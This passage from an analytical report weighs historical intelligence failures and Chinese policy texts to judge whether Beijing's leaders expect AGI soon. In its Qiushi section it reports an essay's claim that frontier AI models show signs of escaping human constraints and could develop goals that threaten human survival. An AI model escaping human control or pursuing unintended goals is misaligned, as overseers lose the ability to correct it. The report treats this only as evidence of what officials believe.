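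Tenet asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. Jeremiah's report was secret, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998) notes that the government released its general content. Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence officials and policymakers had both assumed the BJP would behave as Americans would. American law required heavy sanctions against any country that tested a nuclear weapon, so a test looked foolish from Washington, but the BJP's leaders thought the bomb was worth the sanctions.

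American agencies also missed the preparations at the test site, Pokharan. They had spotted similar work there in late 1995, and many observers credit the diplomatic protests that followed with stopping a test, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the protests also gave Indian officials a chance to learn what American satellites could see. Jervis described this problem with indices that a government knows outsiders are watching. Jeremiah's team considered the preparations hard to detect and to interpret, according to DNA India's account of Tenet's memoirs.

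India's intention to test was largely public, though the date was secret. Christine Fair, a specialist on South Asia, argues that the tests should have been at most a tactical surprise, because Indian scientists had pressed for years to resume testing and the BJP had often said that it would. This is easier to see in hindsight, since parties drop pledges, the BJP gave no date, and earlier Indian governments had several times come close to testing and then held back. Analysts had good reason to doubt that a test would come in any particular month, but once a party that wanted to test had won power, they should have raised their estimate and watched Pokharan more closely.

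Other agencies made the same mistake as the CIA. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau told a reporter, "We were all wrong," according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*.

### The Soviet war scare, 1981 to 1984

In the Cuba and India cases, analysts cared about beliefs mainly as a way to predict an action. In the war scare of the early 1980s, they had to decide whether Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American nuclear first strike, so the belief itself was in dispute. This makes the war scare the closest parallel to estimating what Beijing expects from AI.

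Soviet officials were warning, in public and in private, that the United States might start a nuclear war. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began an effort to detect preparations for a Western strike. It was called RYaN, from the Russian for nuclear missile attack. NATO was about to place new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet planners calculated that these could leave Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet military responded by putting air units in East Germany and Poland on alert.

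In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (May 1984), American analysts said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and that the talk of war was mainly propaganda to turn Western voters against the new missiles. They noted that Soviet forces as a whole had not moved to combat readiness, that Soviet diplomats did not sound frightened, and that most of the military exercises had been planned months or years ahead.

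These were reasonable indicators, but the analysts expressed far too much confidence in them. At the end of the estimate, they acknowledged having inadequate information about the Soviet political leadership's current thinking, the effect of Kremlin politics on military operations, and how the Soviets interpreted American exercises. Those three subjects covered most of the question the analysts were trying to answer.

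The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reached a different conclusion in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). After reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the board judged that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was seeking a military superiority that might lead it to attack without warning. Much of the board's confidence came from information that the 1984 analysts did not have, including the testimony of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and escaped to the West in 1985.

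Some of the evidence was available in June 1984, however, when William Casey, then director of the CIA, sent President Reagan a list of unusual Soviet measures. For example, the army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest, and tractor factories had switched to making tanks. Casey argued that such measures required too much sacrifice to be mere bluster. Some were better evidence of fear than others. A tank factory is useful for many years, so it suits a government that is worried about the next decade. Keeping trucks back from the harvest sacrifices grain this year for readiness this year, which makes more sense if leaders think war could come soon.

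The Board also criticised how analysts treated missing information. When they knew nothing about a Soviet unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed. They found the absence of a force-wide alert reassuring, but did not explain that Americans had not seen one since the Second World War. Officials also told the Board that American technical systems were not set up to detect long-term economic and military preparations. The analysts could reasonably have treated a lack of signs as evidence only if they would probably have detected any that existed.

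Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, doubted the scare for a different reason. He knew the idea of an American first strike was preposterous, so he found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear one. He was right about American intentions, but Soviet leaders did not know what he knew.

During the exercise, on 5 November 1983, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, learned that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert. If the order applied equally to all of them, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to fly within thirty minutes. He advised his commander to keep watching and not to raise American readiness. A month later he read that a second Soviet air army had gone on alert, with preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In a 1989 memorandum, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*,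 he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known.

The Board recommended that analysts set out each major explanation with two weights, one for how likely it was and one for how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it, rather than simply replace one confident answer with another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the Soviet fear is real, and that ignoring a real fear does 100 units of harm while toning down exercises needlessly does 2. The expected harm is then 20 units from ignoring the fear (20% of 100) and 1.6 from toning down the exercises (80% of 2), so caution is the better choice even though the fear is probably not real.

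Kent had warned against a cruder version of this idea, the "worst case" estimate, in which analysts list the most dangerous things a rival could do and assume it may do them all. He thought readers would either tire of the alarms or panic. The Board's method is better because it takes probability into account. But somebody has to choose the numbers for harm, and officials who already favour a policy can choose ones that support it.

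Several historians doubt that Able Archer came close to causing a war. Simon Miles makes the most detailed case in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, drawing on the archives of former Soviet allies. He found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its planners were arguing over which signs of attack a computer should track. They did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had not yet been made.

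Miles also found that the usual account of the exercise depends heavily on Gordievsky, whose recollections appear in four books, so an analyst could mistake one man's memory for four independent sources. Gordievsky's testimony was less dramatic than some of the later accounts. According to Perroots, Gordievsky never believed an attack was coming, suspected that the alarm might be an internal political ploy, and knew nothing about the military alert.

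Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and later the Soviet Union, provided the most important evidence for the sceptical side. In July 1981 he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. His remarks are close to the kind of private evidence found in Goebbels's wartime diary, but they date from more than two years before Able Archer. KGB archives remain largely closed, so better records may exist.

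Part of this disagreement is about timing. Leaders can fear that a rival will be able to destroy them in several years without expecting an attack this month. Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, made this distinction in January 1984, when he wrote that Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead. More recent evidence mostly fits his view. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, sees no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but ample evidence that the risk of war through miscalculation had grown. In 2025 it published further documents showing that Soviet military leaders feared they were vulnerable to a first strike, though this does not mean they expected one.

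The 1984 analysts may have been right that Soviet leaders did not expect imminent war. But by calling the war talk propaganda, they gave the president little reason to consider that some of the fear behind it might be real. The State Department's historians concluded that the matter is still unclear from the available evidence. The department has since removed their 15 pages on Able Archer from its official history.

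### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied on Iraq's long record of deceiving United Nations inspectors, its purchases of equipment that could have military uses, and informants. One informant, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories. After the invasion in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of inspectors, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

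Saddam Hussein had a reason to prove that he had disarmed, because he wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions. But he had also fought an eight-year war with Iran and did not want Iran to know how weak he was. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering this weakness than about how the United States would react when he kept inspectors out. American analysts took behaviour that was partly meant for Iran as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

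The analysts misjudged how likely an unarmed Iraq was to be evasive. Suppose they began with a 50% estimate that Iraq had weapons, and that an armed Iraq would be evasive nine times in ten. If an unarmed Iraq would be evasive only one time in ten, seeing evasiveness should raise the estimate to 90%. But if fear of Iran would make an unarmed Iraq evasive six times in ten, the estimate should rise only to 60%. Analysts who expected an unarmed Iraq to open itself fully to inspection were assuming it would behave as their own government would like to behave.

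Analysts also treated missing evidence as support for their theory. When inspectors found nothing, many analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons, and after that almost no inspection could have changed their minds. More spying might not have helped either. In December 2002, Saddam surprised some of his own generals by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. A spy who reported those generals' honest beliefs a month earlier would have made the estimate worse.

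Official inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, although critics argue that the inquiries overlooked subtler kinds of pressure. Jervis, who studied the case closely, thought that good analysts would still have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction, but would have been much less certain. That seems fair, since Saddam had previously had such weapons and lied about them.

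### Mirror-imaging and its opposite

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons and values things as the analyst's own side does. It usually happens when analysts don't know some part of a rival's thinking and fill it in with their own, often without noticing. Kent's analysts assumed Khrushchev knew what they knew about the American mood. American officials assumed the BJP shared their view of whether a bomb was worth the sanctions.

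An analyst can assume that a rival is rational without mirror-imaging. Sending missiles to Cuba could have been a rational gamble for a leader who wrongly thought that Washington would tolerate them.

Moscow may have made the same kind of mistake about Washington. According to the 1984 estimate, Soviet leaders might have been projecting their own military doctrine onto the United States, including the idea of using an exercise to disguise an attack. Soviet forces had done this before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. RYaN's planners wanted officers to look for signs such as crowded government car parks, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Some of these would make sense before a carefully planned war, but many would also appear in an ordinary American week.

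Intelligence services can also misread a rival by holding on to a preconception after it stops being true. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This belief came from excellent sources on Egyptian planning, not from projecting Israeli thinking onto Egypt, and for a time it was true. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided on a more limited war that did not need those weapons. When Egyptian troops massed at the Suez Canal a year later, Israeli intelligence explained the movements as an exercise and rated war unlikely until almost the last moment.

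The two problems need different remedies. Someone who knew India well might have corrected the American view of the BJP. The Israeli analysts' mistaken belief came from detailed knowledge of Egypt, and they needed to regularly ask whether Sadat still thought as he had the year before.

Analysts can also make the opposite error and treat a rival as completely alien. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin, staffed partly by former communists, to predict Soviet decisions. Its members soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that no Soviet leader would have considered. They reasoned from the official ideology, whereas Khrushchev was a politician with particular habits and worries.

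Treating rivals as alien can also become an excuse for ignoring them. McFarlane recalled in 1988 that Reagan had seen two explanations for the war scare: either the Soviets were faking their fear, or they were "paranoid in strange ways we could not let bother us". Under either explanation, Washington had no need to change anything. Reagan's own words from the time suggest more curiosity. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), he wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with Soviet leaders face to face. He avoided both errors there, because he treated the fear as something an ordinary person might feel in Moscow's position and looked for a way to check.

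### What leaders and agencies pay attention to

Reagan's wish to meet his opponents fits a wider pattern. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo used archives to reconstruct how governments judged a rival's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration facing it during Mikhail Gorbachev's first years in power. She examined whether they relied on the rival's military strength, military doctrine or costly actions, the indicators that theories of international politics recommend.

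She found that political leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders and noticed actions selectively, according to what they already believed. Carter's two main advisers disagreed about Soviet interventions in Africa. Zbigniew Brzezinski saw a plan for expansion, while Cyrus Vance saw Moscow taking advantage of local conflicts. Intelligence services relied mostly on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to measure. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev, but American intelligence estimates changed more slowly because the Soviet arsenal was still there.

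Neither habit is reliably better. Neville Chamberlain came home from meeting Hitler in 1938 with the mistaken impression that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev was largely correct, and it gave him information he could not have got from counting missiles.

If the pattern holds for AI, American agencies will tend to infer Beijing's beliefs from chips and data centres, because those are things they can count. A president who has met Xi Jinping may trust his own impression of Xi more than anything the agencies tell him. The president and the agencies could then disagree without either having good evidence about when Xi expects AGI.

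### What carries over to AI

A photograph settled the argument about Cuba, and seismographs recorded India's tests. Soviet fears are still disputed after forty years, despite a defector's testimony and the archives of several former Soviet allies. An expectation about AGI is much more like those fears than like a missile site, because no satellite image could show that Xi expects AGI by 2030. If analysts misjudge his views, they may never find out. Without such corrections, they have little way of learning how far to trust their own judgement, so they should be slower to use words like "strongly" and "confident".

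Military analysts could also draw on precedent. When Soviet army trucks stayed away from the harvest, analysts paid attention because the same thing had happened before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. No government has yet prepared for AGI and then opened its records, so any list of signs to look for is partly guesswork.

Analysts could easily repeat these errors with AI. An American analyst who expects AGI soon may assume that Xi has seen the same results and drawn the same conclusion, and sceptical analysts may assume he shares their doubts. Both would be repeating Kent's mistake about Khrushchev. They would do better to find out who briefs Xi on AI and which reports he trusts.

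The Iraqi case suggests asking whom a statement or silence is meant for. If Beijing is vague about its most advanced AI work, it may be hiding a programme from Washington, but it may also be hiding a weakness from Taiwan or its own investors. The Israeli case suggests putting a date on every judgement about what a leadership thinks. An account of Xi's views that was correct two years ago could be out of date after one impressive model or persuasive briefing.

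The Board's advice about weighing the harm of each error is harder to apply to AI. In November 1983, Perroots had a cautious option with very few drawbacks, which was to leave American forces as they were. Washington now has no option with so few drawbacks. If it wrongly decides that Beijing expects AGI soon, it may rush to build dangerous systems to beat a rival that isn't racing. The opposite mistake may lead it to slow down and let a determined rival overtake it. Officials who are unsure what Beijing believes therefore can't simply choose the cautious policy, because they would first have to agree on which policy is cautious.

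## What do China's official texts say about AGI?

China's leaders publish a great deal about AI. Since 2017 they have issued national plans for it and let the state press summarise their closed study sessions, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the country's main AI conference. The Chinese term for AGI appears in only a few of the most important texts, usually in a single clause, and none of them gives a date for AGI.

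### Which texts carry the most authority

Chinese officials treat some documents as orders and others as opinions, so an analyst has to know who backs a text before judging how much its wording matters. The table ranks the documents roughly from most to least authoritative, with signed essays last because their authority varies so much.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Weakness as evidence of belief |
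|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi | Xi himself | He may be trying to win over a particular audience |
| Politburo readout | The party's top two dozen officials | It is a short summary that leaves out the discussion |
| Five-year plan | The party's Central Committee and the national legislature | It is so broad that most technologies get a mention |
| State Council opinion | China's cabinet | Its purpose is to give ministries and provinces tasks |
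| Ministry or local plan | One ministry, province or city | Officials have reason to outdo the centre's targets |
| Signed essay | The author and, to a lesser degree, the journal's editors | The leadership need not agree with every sentence |

The current five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026), says at the start that it is based on the Central Committee's recommendations and sets out the state's strategic intentions. Lower-level officials turn such intentions into numerical targets. For example, in the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ministries undertake to select 1,000 benchmark companies.

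Local officials often promise more than the central government asks for. The national AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027. Four months later, Chongqing's city government promised in *重庆市推动"人工智能+"行动方案* (2025) to pass 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027. Several local governments have also published plans for AGI, and the same habit may explain some of their enthusiasm. These plans are good evidence of what local officials think will please Beijing, but much weaker evidence of what Xi expects.

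Official Chinese statements on AI often repeat set phrases. Chinese leaders were already calling for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018, so readers learn almost nothing when the phrase appears again, however reassuring or ominous it sounds. New wording is more informative. In 2025 Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, noticed that the leadership had described AI's risks as "unprecedented" for the first time.

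### One term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "in general use". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a research post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three translations that depend on context: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence.

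Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots that write letters, translate and answer questions about tax. These chatbots are general-purpose AI, but that does not make them AGI. Some Chinese trade writers meant only general-purpose AI when they wrote in 2024 that the industry had already entered the age of 通用人工智能 with large language models.

Counting how often the term appears would therefore mix support for chatbots with support for AGI. The surrounding words, or the official English version if there is one, sometimes show which the drafters meant.

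### The 2017 plan and the 2023 readout

The State Council published its first national AI strategy, the "New Generation AI Development Plan" (*新一代人工智能发展规划*), in July 2017. It opens by calling AI a strategic technology that will lead the future and a new focus of international competition. One phrase refers to mathematical models and theory for "data-driven" general AI (通用人工智能).

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, treats this phrase as the start of a long official pursuit of AGI. He argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI moved "from implicit objective to explicit policy goal" over the next eight years. But he also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, which is hard to reconcile with his own quotation from the plan. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*,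 thinks readers could safely take the 2017 term to mean general-purpose AI. Her reading seems more likely, since a research topic in mathematical theory is weak evidence of a national goal.

The Politburo took up the term in April 2023, five months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Heide, this was the first time a Politburo readout had promoted it. The whole passage is one sentence: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. In English, China should attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation and attach importance to preventing risks.

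*Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the party's economic policy, then defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That description sounds more ambitious than a chatbot, because a general-purpose tool need not be autonomous or creative. But the newspaper did not compare the system with human ability, which is central to most definitions of AGI. Its definition could fit a good language model or a machine that replaces a research institute.

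Officials in the city of Beijing acted on the sentence within weeks, mostly by setting out to help companies train large models. They planned to pool and subsidise computing power, borrow more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, and sign up nine initial partners to supply training data. They also proposed research into "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people intend, and into "new paths" to 通用人工智能 (general AI) through robotics and systems modelled on the brain. So the city mainly read the Politburo as asking for Chinese equivalents of ChatGPT, though a smaller part of its programme aimed at something more like AGI.

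### Who briefed the Politburo in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. It holds study sessions on various topics about every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, the members discuss the topic and Xi gives a speech. The public sees only a summary, which for this session is *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from Xinhua, the state news agency.

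According to the summary, Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, Chinese-made advanced chips and software, and AI that was "strongly oriented toward applications". The summary did not include the term 通用人工智能, which the Politburo had endorsed two years earlier.

The absence of AGI from Xinhua's summary is weak evidence that the leaders had lost interest in it or that nobody in the room discussed it. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, that the summary also omitted generative AI, large language models and agents. China's leaders certainly knew about large language models in April 2025, because DeepSeek's had made headlines around the world three months before.

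The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Toner described him as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, and took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest developments. Qian sees his selection as the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence at the top. Zheng thinks AGI must sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change, as well as process data. In July 2025 he told China's main AI conference that a system should take a broad goal, break it into tasks, act, and use the results to keep refining its own behaviour.

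Toner and Qian may both be right about Zheng, but neither could know what he told the Politburo. If he did talk about AGI, he probably described machines that learn slowly through contact with the physical world, rather than the software that some American companies expect to improve itself within months. After such a briefing, the Politburo could believe in AGI and still see little reason to hurry. The lecture was also only one afternoon's briefing, and Xi presumably receives many private reports on AI from people Xinhua never names.

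Other specialists disagreed about what Xi meant when he spoke of the need to seize the moment and "win superiority" in AI. Johnson calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable goal. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who also wrote for DigiChina, thinks Beijing believes it can win through adoption and is not racing for AGI. Xi could have said "win superiority" about electric cars, so the phrase does little to support Johnson's reading.

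### Are there AGI targets in the AI+ plan?

The State Council issued the AI+ plan on 21 August 2025 (State Council 2025). Johnson wrote that the plan "codified AGI-linked targets into national modernization benchmarks", but Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, says it makes no direct reference to AGI.

Chan is right. The term for AGI, 通用人工智能, does not appear in the Chinese original of the State Council's plan (国务院 2025). The plan's two numerical targets are for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, home appliances, wearables and robots, so China could make much of the progress towards 90% by selling people new phones.

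Johnson reaches his conclusion by treating agents and large models as a form of "applied AGI". He also adds the word "general" when he paraphrases the plan as urging companies to become "AI-native", with operating logics "rooted in general intelligence". The Chinese phrase, 基于人工智能, means "based on artificial intelligence", and CSET's translators render it that way.

The State Council's AI+ plan leaves room for AGI research. It supports "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures and very large computing clusters, and it encourages young researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories" (无人区). Xi had used that last phrase about AI in 2018, so it was not a new signal. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories interpret the plan creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. But allowing scientists to pursue AGI is different from setting targets for it. If supporting powerful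 models were enough to make a target "AGI-linked", almost any ambitious AI policy in any country would qualify.

### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The term reappeared seven months later in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. The plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robotics and swarms of cooperating systems. It then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is fair if the 2017 plan was referring to general-purpose AI rather than AGI, and if a Politburo readout does not count as a policy document.

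Specialists disagree about how to translate 通用人工智能. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, argued in DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan (2026) that the term means "general-purpose" AI and describes how people use a tool, whereas American definitions of AGI emphasise human-like intelligence. Qian replies, in effect, that the drafters list general-purpose large models (通用大模型) separately in the next sentence, so 通用人工智能 must mean something else.

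Qian's reading is the better one. By March 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for years, and a government has little need to explore paths to something its companies already sell. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report on the draft by the state news agency Xinhua, also supports her reading by translating the phrase as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence".

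The choice of verb suggests how much the drafters were promising. Elsewhere in the plan, they use 探索 ("explore") for introducing spring and autumn school holidays and lengthening compulsory education, ideas that officials may try out without committing to a result. They use much stronger language for priorities. Martin Chorzempa found repeated calls to "accelerate" AI development, along with military metaphors about storming fortified positions.

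Chorzempa also counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. AI has become far more important to the government's plans, but AGI has gained only half a sentence. An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, took the brevity as a sign that the drafters did not understand the subject. They may instead have understood it and doubted that AGI would arrive by 2030. Costigan noted that AGI was missing from the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, and concluded that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

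The wording probably originated below the top leadership. It closely resembles a 2023 proposal by Beijing's city government to explore "new paths" to general AI. Qian found that other parts of the passage follow the language of prominent scientists, including the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, who had linked swarms of agents to AGI in a 2025 speech. If scientists supplied the phrase and officials accepted it, the plan is good evidence that AGI has become a respectable idea among central government officials, but weaker evidence that Xi has thought about when it might arrive.

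### Xi on losing control

Xi gave his most important public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He asked how people should get along with thinking machines and warned of "loss of control" (失控). This was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. In January he had warned a Politburo study session of the same danger, but from future technologies in general.

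Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thought this might show concern about flaws in the models' design as well as the harm people do with them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave the warning a prominent place, whereas Chinese leaders had tended to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it briefly in a list.

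Analysts of party language look for changes like these, but it is less clear what Xi meant by them. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or freedom from foreign technology. Arcesati was not convinced that China's leaders share safety researchers' fear of a capable system pursuing goals its makers never intended. Lu suggested that the language changed because Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to show foreign governments that it shares their worries. Xi was speaking to many of those governments, and China wanted them to join the World AI Cooperation Organization it was founding in Shanghai.

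In the same speech, Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years and thought it would decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to stop giving away their best models. His commitment is therefore modest evidence against the near-term reading, although he may simply want foreign customers and could change his mind as the models improve.

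Other officials soon took up his language. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed essay on AI that drew heavily on the Shanghai speech. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, a translation and commentary in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, Puel (2026) reads the essay as part of a wider worry that AI could weaken the party's hold on politics. The essay is worth reading closely because a minister signed it, but Chen was expected to repeat what Xi had said, so his agreement adds little evidence about Xi's views.

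### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival.

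*Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan. The name may be a pseudonym, since party publications often use pen names for articles by a group of writers. *People's Daily*, for example, signs many of its commentaries on foreign affairs "Zhong Sheng". The essay's authority therefore comes almost entirely from the journal. Its editors would be unlikely to print a claim about human extinction that they thought the leadership would object to, so the essay should count for more than a paper from a university or think tank. It should still count for much less than Xi's speech, because a claim the leadership wouldn't object to is not necessarily one Xi would make himself.

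On 27 November the journal's website repeated the passage word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article in one of its columns. This suggests that nobody senior had complained in the eleven days since the essay appeared. Because the editors were copying their own journal, the repetition adds no independent evidence about the leadership's beliefs.

Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* never uses the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), so a search for that term would miss it. The essay instead describes advanced agents that show signs of "continuous self-evolution" and abilities that traditional assessment methods cannot predict. These ideas are closer to what American companies mean by recursive self-improvement than anything in the AI+ plan is.

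### What does silence show?

Chinese officials sometimes use the term AGI in public. The Ministry of Science and Technology backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, the Politburo used the term in 2023, and Shanghai announced a programme on several branches of AGI in April 2025, the same month as the study session that left the term out. If the leadership were hiding its interest in AGI, officials would probably avoid the term everywhere, so secrecy is a poor explanation for its absence from the AI+ plan. China might still have a secret AGI programme, since a government can discuss a technology openly while hiding its most advanced work on it.

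The plan's purpose better explains the omission. The State Council addressed the plan to provinces and ministries, which can put AI into hospitals and factories but cannot do much about AGI. Leaders who expected AGI might well have left it out too. Suppose they had a 40% chance of mentioning AGI in such a plan if the near-term reading were true, and a 20% chance if it were false. An analyst who initially gave the near-term reading a 20% chance should lower that only to about 16% on finding no mention.

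Silence about a kind of research can also mean that people are doing it under another name. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, which reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The laboratory described a "self-evolving closed loop" but did not mention recursive self-improvement, and it presented the research in terms of the AI+ plan's adoption targets. The researchers may have chosen the State Council's language because it would bring them more support than a Californian term, not because they were hiding anything.

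Parts of the Five-Year Plan unrelated to AI may be more revealing than the missing term. The drafters want 65% of young people to enter higher education and want to expand both undergraduate and postgraduate places. This would be a strange priority for leaders who expected machines to do nearly all mental work by 2031. But the target is only modest evidence, as other ministries' plans are, and universities do more than train workers.

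### What does alarm show?

Qing Yuan had an obvious diplomatic reason to mention human extinction, since a threat to the whole species is about the strongest argument for cooperation. The warning ends a passage on deepfakes, cyberattacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the author concludes that no country can manage such dangers alone. Later the author criticises "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and praises the new organisation in Shanghai.

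But the essay was in Chinese, in a journal that party officials read for guidance. A writer who only wanted to impress foreigners could have chosen a better outlet, and the deepfakes and cyberattacks would have supported the argument without mentioning extinction. So diplomacy probably explains only part of the passage.

Some of the language is borrowed, such as "intelligence explosion", which comes from English-language debates about superintelligence. In 2025, Xi called AI a public good for all humanity, a phrase that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traced to the Venice Statement of 2024, in which Chinese and Western scientists discussed the dangers of AI. The scientists had applied the phrase to AI safety, but Xi applied it to AI itself, in a passage on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Chinese leaders can adopt a phrase from safety researchers and mean something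 quite different by it.

One test of whether the alarm is sincere is what the author wants done about it. Qing Yuan asks in general terms for monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and safety "red lines", and insists that AI must stay under human control. The author would have practical cooperation start with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because these are less sensitive. Qing Yuan doesn't propose limiting the training of powerful models or letting foreign inspectors see them. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion was close would probably ask for more, although an author writing for *Qiushi* may not have been free to.

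The essay should therefore raise an analyst's estimate, but not by much. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders believe AI could threaten human survival. If *Qiushi* would print such a passage 40% of the time when they believe it and 20% of the time when they don't, the estimate rises to 46%. Xi's speech and Chen's essay should not each raise it by as much again. Chen was repeating Xi, and Qing Yuan quotes the Shanghai speech and uses its phrase about inherent and secondary risks, so all three probably reflect one change in the party's line.

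Even a sincere fear of extinction would not show that the leaders expect AGI within five years. Qing Yuan gives no date, and people can worry about an intelligence explosion they think is decades away. The essay is harder to reconcile with the ordinary-technology reading, because few people worry that a technology like electricity will develop its own goals. It fits the hedging reading at least as well as the near-term one.

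## What do China's budgets, chip purchases and data centres show?

Analysts can test the three readings against China's spending only if they say beforehand what each one predicts, because otherwise almost any budget will seem to fit. AI chips lose their value quickly, so leaders who expected AGI soon should want as many as possible now and tolerate a lot of waste to get them.

| | Near-term reading | Hedging reading | Ordinary-technology reading |
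|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI chips | Buy every one available | Get enough for the best laboratories while building up Chinese chipmakers | Buy or refuse them as trade and industrial policy require |
| Compute | Concentrate it in a few huge training clusters | Keep track of it, so that the state could concentrate it later | Spread it among regions and industries |
| Waste | Accept it wherever it saves time | Accept some, to keep several lines of research open | Treat it as bad investment and cut it |

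The last two columns overlap, so spending is mainly a test of the near-term reading.

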